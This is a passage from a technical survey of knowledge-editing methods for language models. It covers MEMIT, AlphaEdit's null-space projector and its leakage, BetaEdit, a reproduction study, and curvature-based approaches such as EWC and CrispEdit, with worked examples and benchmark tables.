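| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 53.1 | 51.4 | 51.5 |

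RLSEdit clearly outperformed the other methods on Llama-3 and roughly matched AlphaEdit on Qwen. It was also better than the other methods at preserving Llama-3's scores on tests of language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

Most of the gain over MEMIT probably comes from accounting for past edits. Removing the penalty on distance from the original weights lowered efficacy on Llama-3 only to 87.0, and Qwen did best without it. MEMIT's 49.7 also matches the score Gupta and colleagues found for MEMIT without a history term. Batch size also matters, since batches of 100 mean only 100 separate updates. When Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 one at a time, MEMIT failed completely even with a history term, though it had scored 87.1 on efficacy after 5,000.

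Older edits fade under RLSEdit as well. After all 10,000 edits, Wang and colleagues measured efficacy on the earliest ones. It was 81.3 for the first 4,000 and 71.2 for the first 500, which was still higher than for any of the other methods.

RLSEdit and ENCORE both kept the model working on general benchmarks through 10,000 edits, but many facts about subjects similar to the edited ones changed. Specificity was 60.6 with RLSEdit and 60.1 with ENCORE, well below the 89.5 that Suresh and Hariharan measured for Llama-3-8B before any editing.

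## Edits confined to directions that stored facts do not use

MEMIT's penalty discourages changes to a layer's existing outputs, but every edit still causes some. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent these changes by editing weights only in directions of key space that the preserved keys do not use. An edit in these directions can be as large as necessary without changing the layer's output for any preserved key.

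The mathematics is correct, but in real models ordinary text uses every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit has to treat the lightly used directions as if they were empty, so its edits still do some damage. Later papers have measured this damage and tried to reduce it, and one argues that the projection contributes little to AlphaEdit's good results.

### How AlphaEdit builds its projector

AlphaEdit computes the preserved keys $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. It finds the unused directions in three steps.

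1. Decompose the matrix. The program writes $K_0K_0^{\top} = U\Lambda U^{\top}$. The columns $u_i$ of $U$ are perpendicular directions in key space. Each has an eigenvalue $\sigma_i$ on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, which is the sum of the squared components of all preserved keys along that direction.
2. Keep the near-empty directions. The program discards every direction whose eigenvalue is above a threshold (0.01 in the paper) and collects the rest in a matrix $\hat U$.
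3. Build the projector, $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$. Multiplying a key by $P$ removes its components along the discarded directions and leaves the others as they were.

AlphaEdit then looks for a weight change of the form $\Delta P$, which responds only to the part of a key that survives the projection. If the eigenvalue of every kept direction $u$ is exactly zero, the guarantee takes two lines to prove:

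$$\|K_0^{\top}u\|^2 = u^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}u = 0 \;\text{ for every kept } u, \text{ so } PK_0 = 0$$

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = WK_0$$

The proof works for any $\Delta$, so it also covers the sum of any number of edits.

Since the projector takes care of the preserved keys, Fang and colleagues drop MEMIT's penalty on them. AlphaEdit minimises

$$\|\Delta PK_1 - R_1\|^2 + \|\Delta PK_p\|^2 + \mu\|\Delta P\|^2$$

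The first two terms are MEMIT's error on the new facts and its history term, with the keys of past edits in $K_p$. The third keeps the update small, and the paper sets $\mu$ to 1. Setting the derivative to zero, and using $P^2 = P$, gives

$$\Delta P = R_1K_1^{\top}P\,(K_1K_1^{\top}P + K_pK_p^{\top}P + \mu I)^{-1}$$

The method only penalises changes to past edits, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The projector depends only on $K_0$, so the program computes it once and reuses it. A batch of 100 edits to Llama-3-8B took 223.2 seconds, compared with 222.5 for MEMIT.

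### The projection in the two-key example

In the example, $K_0K_0^{\top} = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$ and the new key is $k_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the threshold lies between 0.1 and 1, AlphaEdit treats the second direction as empty. The projector cuts the new key down to $(0, 0.8)$, and with $\mu$ close to zero the edit is

$$\Delta W = 1.25\,r\,(0,\; 1)$$

With the weights $(3, 0)$ and an intended shift of 1, the edited weights are $(3, 1.25)$. The output for the new key rises from 1.8 to exactly 2.8, and the output for the preserved key $(1, 0)$ stays at 3.

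But ordinary text uses the second direction a little, so the squared disturbance to the preserved keys is $1.25^2 \times 0.1|r|^2 \approx 0.156|r|^2$. ROME's exact edit, which comes from a penalty, causes $0.148|r|^2$. ROME's formula gives the exact edit that disturbs these keys least, so a projected edit can at best equal it.

The difference is much larger when the new key lies close to a heavily used direction. The table compares three exact edits for the original key and for $(0.96, 0.28)$, which also has length 1:

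| Exact edit | Disturbance for key $(0.6, 0.8)$ | Disturbance for key $(0.96, 0.28)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weight change | 0.424 | 0.929 |
| Penalised (ROME) | 0.148 | 0.586 |
| Projected | 0.156 | 1.276 |

For the second key, projecting is worse than taking no precautions. Only 0.28 of the key remains after the projection, so the weight change has to be large to compensate. With $\mu = 1$ the update stays small, but it reaches only 7% of its target. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes the same weakness in AlphaEdit, whose edits can fail when their keys overlap strongly with the directions that existing keys use most.

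### The original results

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of three models, in batches of 100:

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
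| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT2-XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

They also tested general abilities with six tasks, including MMLU, judging whether film reviews are positive and recognising grammatical sentences. AlphaEdit kept Llama-3-8B's scores at their original level through 3,000 edits, while the other methods' scores were close to zero after 2,000. These were very good results for 2024. According to the paper, adding the projection to MEMIT takes a single line of code.

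The gain in efficacy is large only on Llama-3, and the projection may not explain all of it. MEMIT with a history term scored 87.1 on Llama-3 in the stricter tests by Liu and colleagues, even after 5,000 single edits. Fang and colleagues include that term in their formula for MEMIT, but their MEMIT baseline scored 65.7, which suggests that it ran without the term.

Specificity on Llama-3 also fell by more than 21 points, despite the guarantee that an exact null space would leave every preserved fact unchanged. This drop was possible because the neighbouring facts in the test were not among those that $K_0$ protects and the null space was not exact.

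### Why the guarantee fails in practice

The matrix $K_0K_0^{\top}$ is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over the preserved keys $k$. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) points out that this sum is invertible once it includes as many linearly independent keys as each key has components. GPT2-XL's keys have 6,400 components, and MEMIT normally collects keys from 44 million tokens. An invertible matrix has no zero eigenvalues, so if the preserved keys are sampled broadly enough to represent everything the model knows, the null space contains no direction for an edit to use.

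This is why AlphaEdit needs a threshold. The paper gives 0.01, while Liu and colleagues use 0.02. Below it the program treats an eigenvalue as zero, although it isn't, and each edit changes the outputs on preserved keys slightly. This change is the leakage. If $\tau$ is the threshold, its squared size is

$$\|\Delta PK_0\|^2 = \sum_{\text{kept } i}\sigma_i\|\Delta u_i\|^2 \le \tau\,\|\Delta P\|^2$$

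A low threshold thus limits the leakage only if the weight change is also small. The same bound applies to the combined change from many edits, which can be large. Gupta and colleagues found that 10,000 AlphaEdit edits doubled the norm of the edited matrices, so the combined change must have been at least as large in norm as the original weights.

Even an exact null space would protect only what the sample covers. Fang and colleagues recomputed $K_0$ from smaller samples of their data. On Llama-3, specificity fell from 67.9 with all the data to 63.5 with half of it and 56.1 with a tenth. Efficacy fell less, from 98.9 to 95.2 with a tenth of the data. Sample size therefore matters a great deal for neighbouring facts, and these results give no reason to think that 100,000 facts are enough.

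Editing several layers creates a further problem. Sugawara and Okada (2026) note in *FedAlphaEdit* that edits to lower layers shift the internal vectors from which the model computes the keys of higher layers. AlphaEdit edits layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3 but computes each layer's projector from the unedited model. When the edit to layer 4 changes any of that layer's outputs on a passage, layer 5 receives slightly different keys for that passage, and its projector no longer matches them.

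Liu and colleagues measured the leakage directly, as the norm of $(W + \Delta)K_0 - V_0$, where $V_0$ holds the original outputs. They made 2,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit's leakage was nonzero, grew with the number of edits, and was often larger than MEMIT's, with or without a history term.

AlphaEdit leaks more than MEMIT even though it uses a constraint rather than a penalty, probably for the reason given in the two-key example. MEMIT penalises changes in each direction according to how much ordinary text uses that direction. AlphaEdit treats all directions below its eigenvalue threshold alike, so it can change a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.009 as freely as one with 0.00001.

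The protection can also disappear when several parties combine their edits. Sugawara and Okada studied institutions that each edit a copy of a model with AlphaEdit and send the weight changes to a server, which merges them. An existing merging rule multiplies each change by a matrix $M_i$ that reflects the keys its sender edited. The merged change contains terms of the form $\Delta_iPM_i$, and $PM_iK_0$ is generally not zero even if $PK_0$ is. On GPT2-XL with 5,000 edits, up to 14% of the merged change, measured by its norm, lay outside the allowed directions. Edit success was 97.1 and specificity 64.4 when all the edits were made in one place, but merging lowered them to 79.7 and 60.2. Merging with weights that take the projector $P$ into account recovered the specificity and most of the edit success.

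### Whether the projection is what helps

AlphaEdit differs from plain MEMIT in its projector, its history term and its penalty on the size of the update. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the projector from that of the penalty. On Llama-3-8B they found that only a few dozen directions exceeded the default threshold, so the projector was almost the identity matrix and left the update nearly unchanged.

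They then switched off the projector and changed nothing else. Efficacy, generalization and specificity were nearly the same as with it on over most of the range of $\mu$ that they tried. With the projector on, changing $\mu$ had a large effect. Performance collapsed at $\mu = 10^{-5}$ and was largely restored at $\mu = 10$.

Yang and colleagues tested a stricter setting by lowering the threshold from its default, so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity rose, but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply, evidently because storing the new facts required some of the removed directions.

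Fang and colleagues, however, found that when they added the projection to MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE, editing scores rose by 28% on average and general-ability scores by 43%. Both findings can be right if the projection helps editors that lack another effective control on their updates but adds little to an editor that already penalises the size of its updates. The few dozen directions the projection removes are, after all, the ones ordinary text uses most.

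Still, switching off one component tests more directly what that component does inside AlphaEdit, and the result agrees with the leakage bound, which depends as much on the size of the update as on the threshold. Yang and colleagues then replaced the projector with a penalty that is higher for weights to which the model's predictions are more sensitive. On Llama-3, this raised specificity from 73.3 to 75.7 and left efficacy unchanged at almost 100.

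### Projectors that also cover past edits

Yang and colleagues tested a projector that comes from ordinary text and never changes. It takes no account of the facts that earlier edits have added. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, update the projector after every batch. They take the part of the last batch's keys that the projector still lets through, find a set of perpendicular directions $Q$ that spans it, and remove those directions:

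$$P_t = P_{t-1} - QQ^{\top}$$

If EvoEdit keeps every such direction, later edits leave earlier ones exactly as they were. But under AlphaEdit, the keys of past edits still have large components in the allowed directions. Lyu and colleagues tracked these components over 10,000 edits and found that they became several orders of magnitude larger than under EvoEdit. EvoEdit also runs up to 3.5 times as fast as earlier methods because it works with a few directions at a time instead of the full matrix.

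Every edit with an independent key uses up one direction, so an exact version of the method would run out of directions on GPT2-XL after at most 6,400 edits. EvoEdit avoids this by ignoring directions that the new keys use only weakly, which makes its guarantee approximate too.

BetaEdit, the method of Liu and colleagues, combines such a projector with the penalty that AlphaEdit had dropped. For the $t$-th edit it uses

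$$\Delta_t = R_tK_t^{\top}P_t\big(\mu I + (K_tK_t^{\top} + C_t)P_t\big)^{-1}, \qquad C_t = \lambda K_0K_0^{\top} + \sum_{i<t}K_iK_i^{\top}$$

The matrix $C_t$ adds up the preserved keys and the keys of all past edits. It enters the formula as a penalty, which limits the leakage. BetaEdit also computes the projector $P_t$ from $C_t$, so it protects past edits as well as pretrained facts. Recomputing the projector takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues do it only every 1,000 edits. With $P_t = I$ and $\mu = 0$, the formula would be MEMIT's with a history term.

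They compared the methods on CounterFact with one edit at a time, gave MEMIT a history term, and used their strict measure of efficacy:

| Model and method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MEMIT | 97.0 | 85.3 | 0 |
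| Qwen3-4B, BetaEdit | 98.0 | 90.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

BetaEdit was the only method tested that still worked at 10,000 edits on Llama-3 and Qwen3. It also preserved both models' general abilities, with MMLU scores of 57.4 and 59.2, compared with 10.0 for a collapsed model.

Results for neighbouring facts were much worse. The strict measure of specificity, which requires the correct answer to be the top prediction, fell from 21.8 to 10.2 on Llama-3 and from 14.0 to 3.8 on Qwen3. The models remained usable, but each lost more than half of the neighbouring facts it could originally recall.

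BetaEdit's advantage also depends on the dataset. On ZsRE, a set of question-and-answer edits, BetaEdit scored 96.6 on Llama-3 after 10,000 edits, and MEMIT with a history term scored 93.2. On Qwen3, the scores were 92.1 and 90.0. AlphaEdit scored zero on both models.

Liu and colleagues tested BetaEdit without each of its two additions, the penalty and the refreshed projector. On Llama-3 with CounterFact, removing either one reduced efficacy to zero by 5,000 edits. On GPT-J, removing either made almost no difference. Efficacy at 5,000 edits was 95.9 without the penalty, 96.2 without the refreshed projector and 96.6 with both. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, also needs tuning. Llama-3 collapsed with $\lambda$ at 0 or 10, and the edits became less effective with $\lambda$ at 10,000.

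One comparison in these figures counts against AlphaEdit's original design. BetaEdit without the refresh, which has a fixed projector, a penalty and a history term, failed on Llama-3 at 5,000 edits. MEMIT, which has the penalty and the history term but no projector, scored 87.1. The fixed projector didn't prevent the failure, but this comparison doesn't show that it does harm, because the two runs probably used penalties of different strengths.

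When Liu and colleagues added a refreshed projector to MEMIT and two related editors, all three stayed effective through 10,000 edits on both Llama-3 and GPT-J. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues. A projector built only from ordinary text removes few directions and has little effect, while one that also covers past edits can keep a long sequence of edits from failing.

### The 2026 reproduction

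Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments with the official code, then tried other models and longer sequences of edits. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, the main scores (efficacy, generalization and specificity) were within about one point of the published figures on CounterFact and about two points on ZsRE.

The method also worked well on some newer models. Qwen2.5-3B reached 99.8 on efficacy, and its specificity fell only from 84.0 to 80.0. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B reached 91.7 and 97.5 on efficacy, but lost more specificity.

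AlphaEdit failed on two others. On Phi-3, efficacy was 46.4 before editing and 48.9 afterwards, and on ZsRE it fell from 2.2 to zero. The first of these results is weak evidence about AlphaEdit, because the test didn't work on the unedited model either. After "The capital of France is", the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 and "Berlin" 0.00017, although it wrote fluent and accurate text. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's design, which merges several weight matrices into one, causes errors in the step that locates a fact. They haven't tested this, and the matrix that AlphaEdit edits is not one of the merged ones.

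The failure on Gemma-2 looks more genuine, although part of it came from the evaluation code, which treated a marker at the start of each answer as the answer itself. With that corrected, the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.20 and "Berlin" 0.00014. But editing still raised efficacy only to 45.3 and cut specificity from 86.1 to 55.2.

Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a normalisation step that Gemma-2 applies to a feedforward layer's output before adding it to the rest of the model's computation. The step rescales the output, so an edit no longer has the simple additive effect that AlphaEdit assumes. This could explain why the edits failed to store new facts. It can't by itself explain the damage to old facts, because if an edit leaves the layer's output for a preserved key unchanged, the normalised output is unchanged too.

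There were earlier hints that AlphaEdit depends on the model. On phi-1.5, Fang and colleagues themselves had measured an efficacy of only 70.8.

### Beyond 3,000 edits

The original tests stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000, testing general abilities after every thousand. The scores for Llama-3-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed fairly stable at first and then fell steeply:

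| Test | Unedited | 3,000 edits | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| XSTest (refusals) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

XSTest mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. After 5,000 edits, Llama-3-8B still handled them as well as the unedited model did. By 6,000 edits its score had dropped to 0.33, and it stayed there as edits continued.

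If the two kinds of request are equally common and the score is an average over both, a model gets 0.33 by treating every request the same way. It could be refusing everything, answering everything, or producing text that the scoring program always counts as one or the other. So the edits ruined the model's ability to tell the two kinds apart, but the score alone doesn't show that the model became more willing to help with dangerous requests. The BoolQ score also collapsed in the same interval, which suggests a general breakdown more than a specific loss of safety training.

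GPT-J and GPT2-XL declined less, but their scores had less room to fall. Before editing, GPT-J scored only 0.19 on MMLU, and both models scored near 0.4 on XSTest.

Llama-3.2-3B degraded much sooner. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 within 1,000 edits and to 0.09 by 2,000. At that point 97.5% of its edits worked, so the edit scores did not reveal that the model had lost most of its knowledge. The drop contradicts Suresh and Hariharan's own summary, in which no model collapses abruptly and performance is stable up to 3,000 edits. They had to choose the layers and settings for this model themselves, so a poor choice may have caused the drop.

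The efficacy scores from the longer runs are stranger:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

This is the standard measure of efficacy, on which guessing would score about 50. All four models scored about 50 after 5,000 edits, but by 10,000 edits GPT-J had recovered almost completely and Llama-3-8B had recovered partly.

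Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the shared drop may mark the point where the null space fills up, and leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. An artefact seems more likely. The 97.8% score at 10,000 edits covers all of them, so only about 220 failed. That means at least 4,780 of the first 5,000 worked at the end, although the midway evaluation had shown half of them as lost. Nothing in AlphaEdit's formula would restore lost edits, since each update targets only the current batch.

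The 5,000-edit scores also conflict with the ability tests, in which Llama-3-8B was still largely intact after that many edits. The score at 10,000 is easier to believe because Wang and colleagues independently measured 66.8 for the same model and number of edits. The evidence that Llama-3-8B is seriously damaged after 10,000 edits is therefore fairly good, but the apparent sharp drop at 5,000 in all four models needs a repeat run before anyone relies on it. The paper's error margins can't be used to judge whether the drop would recur, because they reflect variation between test questions, not between editing runs.

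A fault in text generation makes the results still harder to interpret. Even at 2,000 edits, Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the original scores on two measures of the text that an edited model writes. Fluency, which is low when text is repetitive, was 8–15% lower than Fang and colleagues had reported. Consistency, which compares the text with a reference article about the new answer, was lower by a factor of roughly three to ten.

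They traced part of the problem to the official code's function for generating text from several prompts at once. The function sets up the model's working memory using the length of the shortest prompt, which can garble the output for longer ones. When they replaced the function and ran one prompt at a time, the unedited model's consistency moved closer to the published value, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text.

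The experiments don't show whether another bug remains in the code or AlphaEdit damages a model's writing after only 2,000 edits. Efficacy, generalization and specificity could miss such damage because all three compare the probabilities of short answers. A remaining bug could also have lowered some of the ability scores, because those tests extract the answer from generated text, but it would not easily explain why Llama-3-8B scored normally for the first few thousand edits and then failed.

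## Updates confined to directions that barely affect general ability

MEMIT and AlphaEdit both try to hold a layer's outputs steady on ordinary text. But a shift in those outputs does harm only if it changes the model's predictions, and later layers may largely ignore it. An editor can instead measure the harm by the loss itself. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, write editing as a constrained problem:

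$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{edit}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d\big(L_{cap}(\theta),\, L_{cap}(\theta_0)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The model's weights are $\theta$, and their original values are $\theta_0$. $L_{edit}$ is the loss on the edits, and $L_{cap}$ is the loss on a reference set, a sample of text chosen to represent the abilities worth keeping. The constraint lets the reference loss change by at most $\varepsilon$, as measured by some distance $d$.

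Adding the reference loss to the training objective would enforce this, but that is replay, which requires extra computation at every update. Ikram and colleagues instead summarise the reference set once, by how sharply its loss rises as the weights move in each direction, and reuse that summary for later edits.

### Curvature with two weights

For a small weight change $\delta$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

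$$L_{cap}(\theta_0+\delta) \approx L_{cap}(\theta_0) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. If training has brought the reference loss to a minimum, $g$ is zero and the constraint becomes $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta \le \varepsilon$. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the number $u^{\top}Hu$ is the curvature, which is high if the loss rises steeply that way.

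Suppose that a model's predictions on the reference text depend on two weights only through their sum, with the loss

$$L_{cap} = \tfrac12(w_1 + w_2 - 4)^2$$

The weights are $(3, 1)$, so the loss is zero. Raising $w_1$ alone by 1 increases the loss to 0.5, and raising both weights by 1 increases it to 2. But raising $w_1$ by 1 while lowering $w_2$ by 1 leaves it at zero. The curvature is 2 in the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and zero in the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$.

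Suppose an edit needs $w_1$ to be 4. Gradient descent on the edit changes only $w_1$ and ends at $(4, 1)$, where the reference loss is 0.5. If the program first removes the high-curvature component from every gradient, the weights move along $(1, -1)$ and end at $(4, 0)$, which satisfies the edit while the reference loss is still zero.

This approach relies on having enough directions in which the loss barely changes. According to Ikram and colleagues, the loss of a large trained network typically rises steeply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest.

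### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used curvature in a simpler way. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), forbids nothing. It trains on the new task with a penalty for moving each weight away from its old value:

$$L(\theta) = L_{new}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

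The importance $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to weight $i$, and near a minimum it equals the second derivative of the loss. "Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compares the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back and is stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task.

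The first tests of EWC used a series of handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Plain training forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally reduced forgetting, but left the network unable to learn the next task properly. With EWC, the network learned new tasks and retained the old ones. EWC also let one network learn several Atari games in sequence, while plain training never learned more than one. Those agents had other help, though, including a replay buffer for each game and a few game-specific parameters.

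EWC's weakness is that it scores each weight separately. In the two-weight example, both weights have an importance of 1, so EWC penalises the harmless change $(1, -1)$ as heavily as the harmful change $(1, 1)$. No value of $\lambda$ leads to $(4, 0)$. With $\lambda = 1$, for example, the weights end at $(3.5, 1)$, which completes half of the edit and still raises the reference loss to 0.125.

Yang and colleagues' FisherEdit uses the same penalty in a closed-form editor, replacing AlphaEdit's projector with $\lambda\sum F_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2$. Each row of the weight matrix then needs its own solution, because the coefficients $F_{ij}$ differ from row to row. On Qwen2.5-7B, generalization rose from AlphaEdit's 64.2 to 71.1, while efficacy and specificity hardly changed.

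In ordinary finetuning of language models, EWC's results are less encouraging. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that EWC reduced forgetting only by severely limiting what the model learned. The trade-off was milder in *GAIN* (2026), which trained GPT-2 Large on several domains. With the penalty strength $\lambda$ set to 1,000, forgetting was 3.3%. At 100,000 it was −11.7%, meaning that performance on earlier domains improved. The model still adapted to new domains at that setting, though less than with a weaker penalty.

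### Protecting features instead of weights

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Features* that no penalty strength can fully resolve the trade-off between learning new tasks and retaining old ones, because each weight serves many unrelated purposes. They finetuned Gemma-2 9B on eight varied tasks in sequence, applying EWC to the LoRA weights. With the penalty strength $\lambda$ at 100, the model learned each task about as well as without protection, but ended with only 90% of the score it had reached on each. With $\lambda$ at 10,000, it retained 99%, but its average score immediately after learning a task fell from 0.58 to 0.41.

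Their remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, tends to respond to one concept. Ning and colleagues found that the median feedforward unit's contribution to that vector involved between 500 and 1,350 features, depending on the layer. Protecting a weight for one concept therefore also restricts hundreds of others.

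With the autoencoder frozen, training minimises

$$L_{new} + \frac{\beta}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i\max(0,\, d_i - \varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\max(0,\, \varepsilon_p m_i - d_i)^2$$

where $F$ is now the number of features and $d_i$ is the average change in feature $i$. The first penalty protects features: it applies only once a feature has moved by more than the budget $\varepsilon_s$, in proportion to the importance $p_i$ of preserving it. The second pushes the features that the new task uses, measured by $m_i$, to move by at least a minimum amount. Without it, a model could avoid forgetting by learning nothing. If the features are replaced by individual weights, the budget is zero and the second penalty is absent, the formula reduces to EWC.

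One version of the method stores no old data and protects every feature that the new task doesn't use. Another keeps the model's internal vectors for 200 training examples per past task and protects all the features on those. The table gives the average score across all tasks at the end of training:

| Method | Eight varied tasks, Gemma | Ten biomedical tasks, Gemma | Eight varied tasks, Llama-3.1-8B |
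|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.482 | 0.556 |
| EWC | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.564 |
| Features, no stored data | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.575 |
| Features, stored examples | 0.559 | 0.620 | 0.601 |
| Separate LoRA directions for each task | 0.627 | 0.509 | 0.602 |

Without stored data, protecting features was only slightly better than EWC, and on the varied tasks with Gemma the gap was no larger than the variation between training runs. Llama trained with EWC retained more of what it had learned (97% against 93%) but learned less. The larger gains came with stored examples, so they are partly due to a form of replay.

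The evidence for the diagnosis is stronger. Protecting the units important to one task constrained another task's features 91–96% as much as the first task's own. Protecting features instead reduced this to 43–61%. Feature protection also needs less storage, with the version without stored data using 197 KB per task compared with 6.5 GB for EWC. However, it depends on a good autoencoder. Public ones for Llama-3.1 captured only about 57% of the variation in the model's internal vectors, so Ning and colleagues had to train their own.

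Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a related idea on image classifiers. They used an autoencoder to choose which changes in the network's internal vectors to penalise. On one benchmark, the penalty alone gave 28% accuracy. Accuracy reached 76% when they also trained on stored images (replay) and kept the constraints from every earlier task. This again suggests that protecting features works better alongside replay than as a substitute for it.

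The full matrix $H$ is another way, besides an autoencoder, to look beyond single weights. In the two-weight example, it is enough to identify the harmless combination. For a language model, though, $H$ is far too large to compute, and CrispEdit is largely a way of approximating it.

### Measuring the change in a model that is still improving

The quadratic constraint leaves out the gradient $g$, and this omission is safe only at a minimum. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches one. For example, suppose a single weight $w$ is at 3 and the loss is $\tfrac12(w-4)^2$. Raising the weight by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095, and lowering it by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.105. The curvature term alone gives a rise of 0.005 in both cases.

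CrispEdit deals with this by changing the measure of distance. Let $z$ be the model's outputs (its scores for the possible next tokens), $z_0$ the original outputs, and $\ell$ the loss as a function of them. The Bregman divergence subtracts the part of the change that the slope at $z_0$ would predict:

$$D(z, z_0) = \ell(z) - \ell(z_0) - \nabla\ell(z_0)^{\top}(z - z_0)$$

In the one-weight example it is 0.005 in both directions. Its gradient with respect to the weights is $J^{\top}(\nabla\ell(z) - \nabla\ell(z_0))$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. This is zero at the original weights, whether or not training has converged. The first term that remains is quadratic:

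$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}H_zJ\big]$$

$H_z$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. $G$ never has negative curvature, while the Hessian may have it away from a minimum.

With the usual loss for language models, the divergence is exactly the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions, because the part of the loss that depends on the correct token is linear in $z$ and cancels. CrispEdit's constraint is therefore a local approximation to the KL penalty used in replay. It limits how far predictions move, whether they get better or worse. In the one-weight example, lowering the weight raises the loss by 0.105 but the divergence by only 0.005. Using the divergence means CrispEdit no longer needs a converged model, but a small divergence doesn't guarantee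 an equally small rise in the loss.

### Rotate, mask and rotate back

The matrix that editors change in one layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 59 million weights. Its Gauss-Newton matrix would have more than three quadrillion entries. CrispEdit uses an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces its part of $G$ with a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices:

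$$G \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[bb^{\top}]$$

The vector $a$ is the input to the weight matrix, called the key in earlier sections, so $A$ is essentially the statistic that MEMIT and AlphaEdit already use. The matrix $S$ is new. The vector $b$ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output, so $S$ records which shifts in that output would alter the model's predictions. The two matrices together have about 222 million entries. The approximation assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its output, which is only roughly true.

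The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of the eigenvalues of its factors. CrispEdit can therefore project the gradient $Q$ of the edit loss without ever building the large matrix:

$$Q^{proj} = U_{out}\big((U_{out}^{\top}\,Q\,U_{in})\odot M\big)\,U_{in}^{\top}$$

The columns of $U_{in}$ and $U_{out}$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. Multiplying by them rotates the gradient so that each entry represents one pairing of an input direction with an output direction. The mask $M$ contains ones and zeros, and multiplying by it entry by entry ($\odot$) removes the pairings with high curvature. The last step rotates the result back. The program removes the pairings with the highest curvature until they account for a threshold share $\gamma$ of the total, so a higher $\gamma$ removes more pairings.

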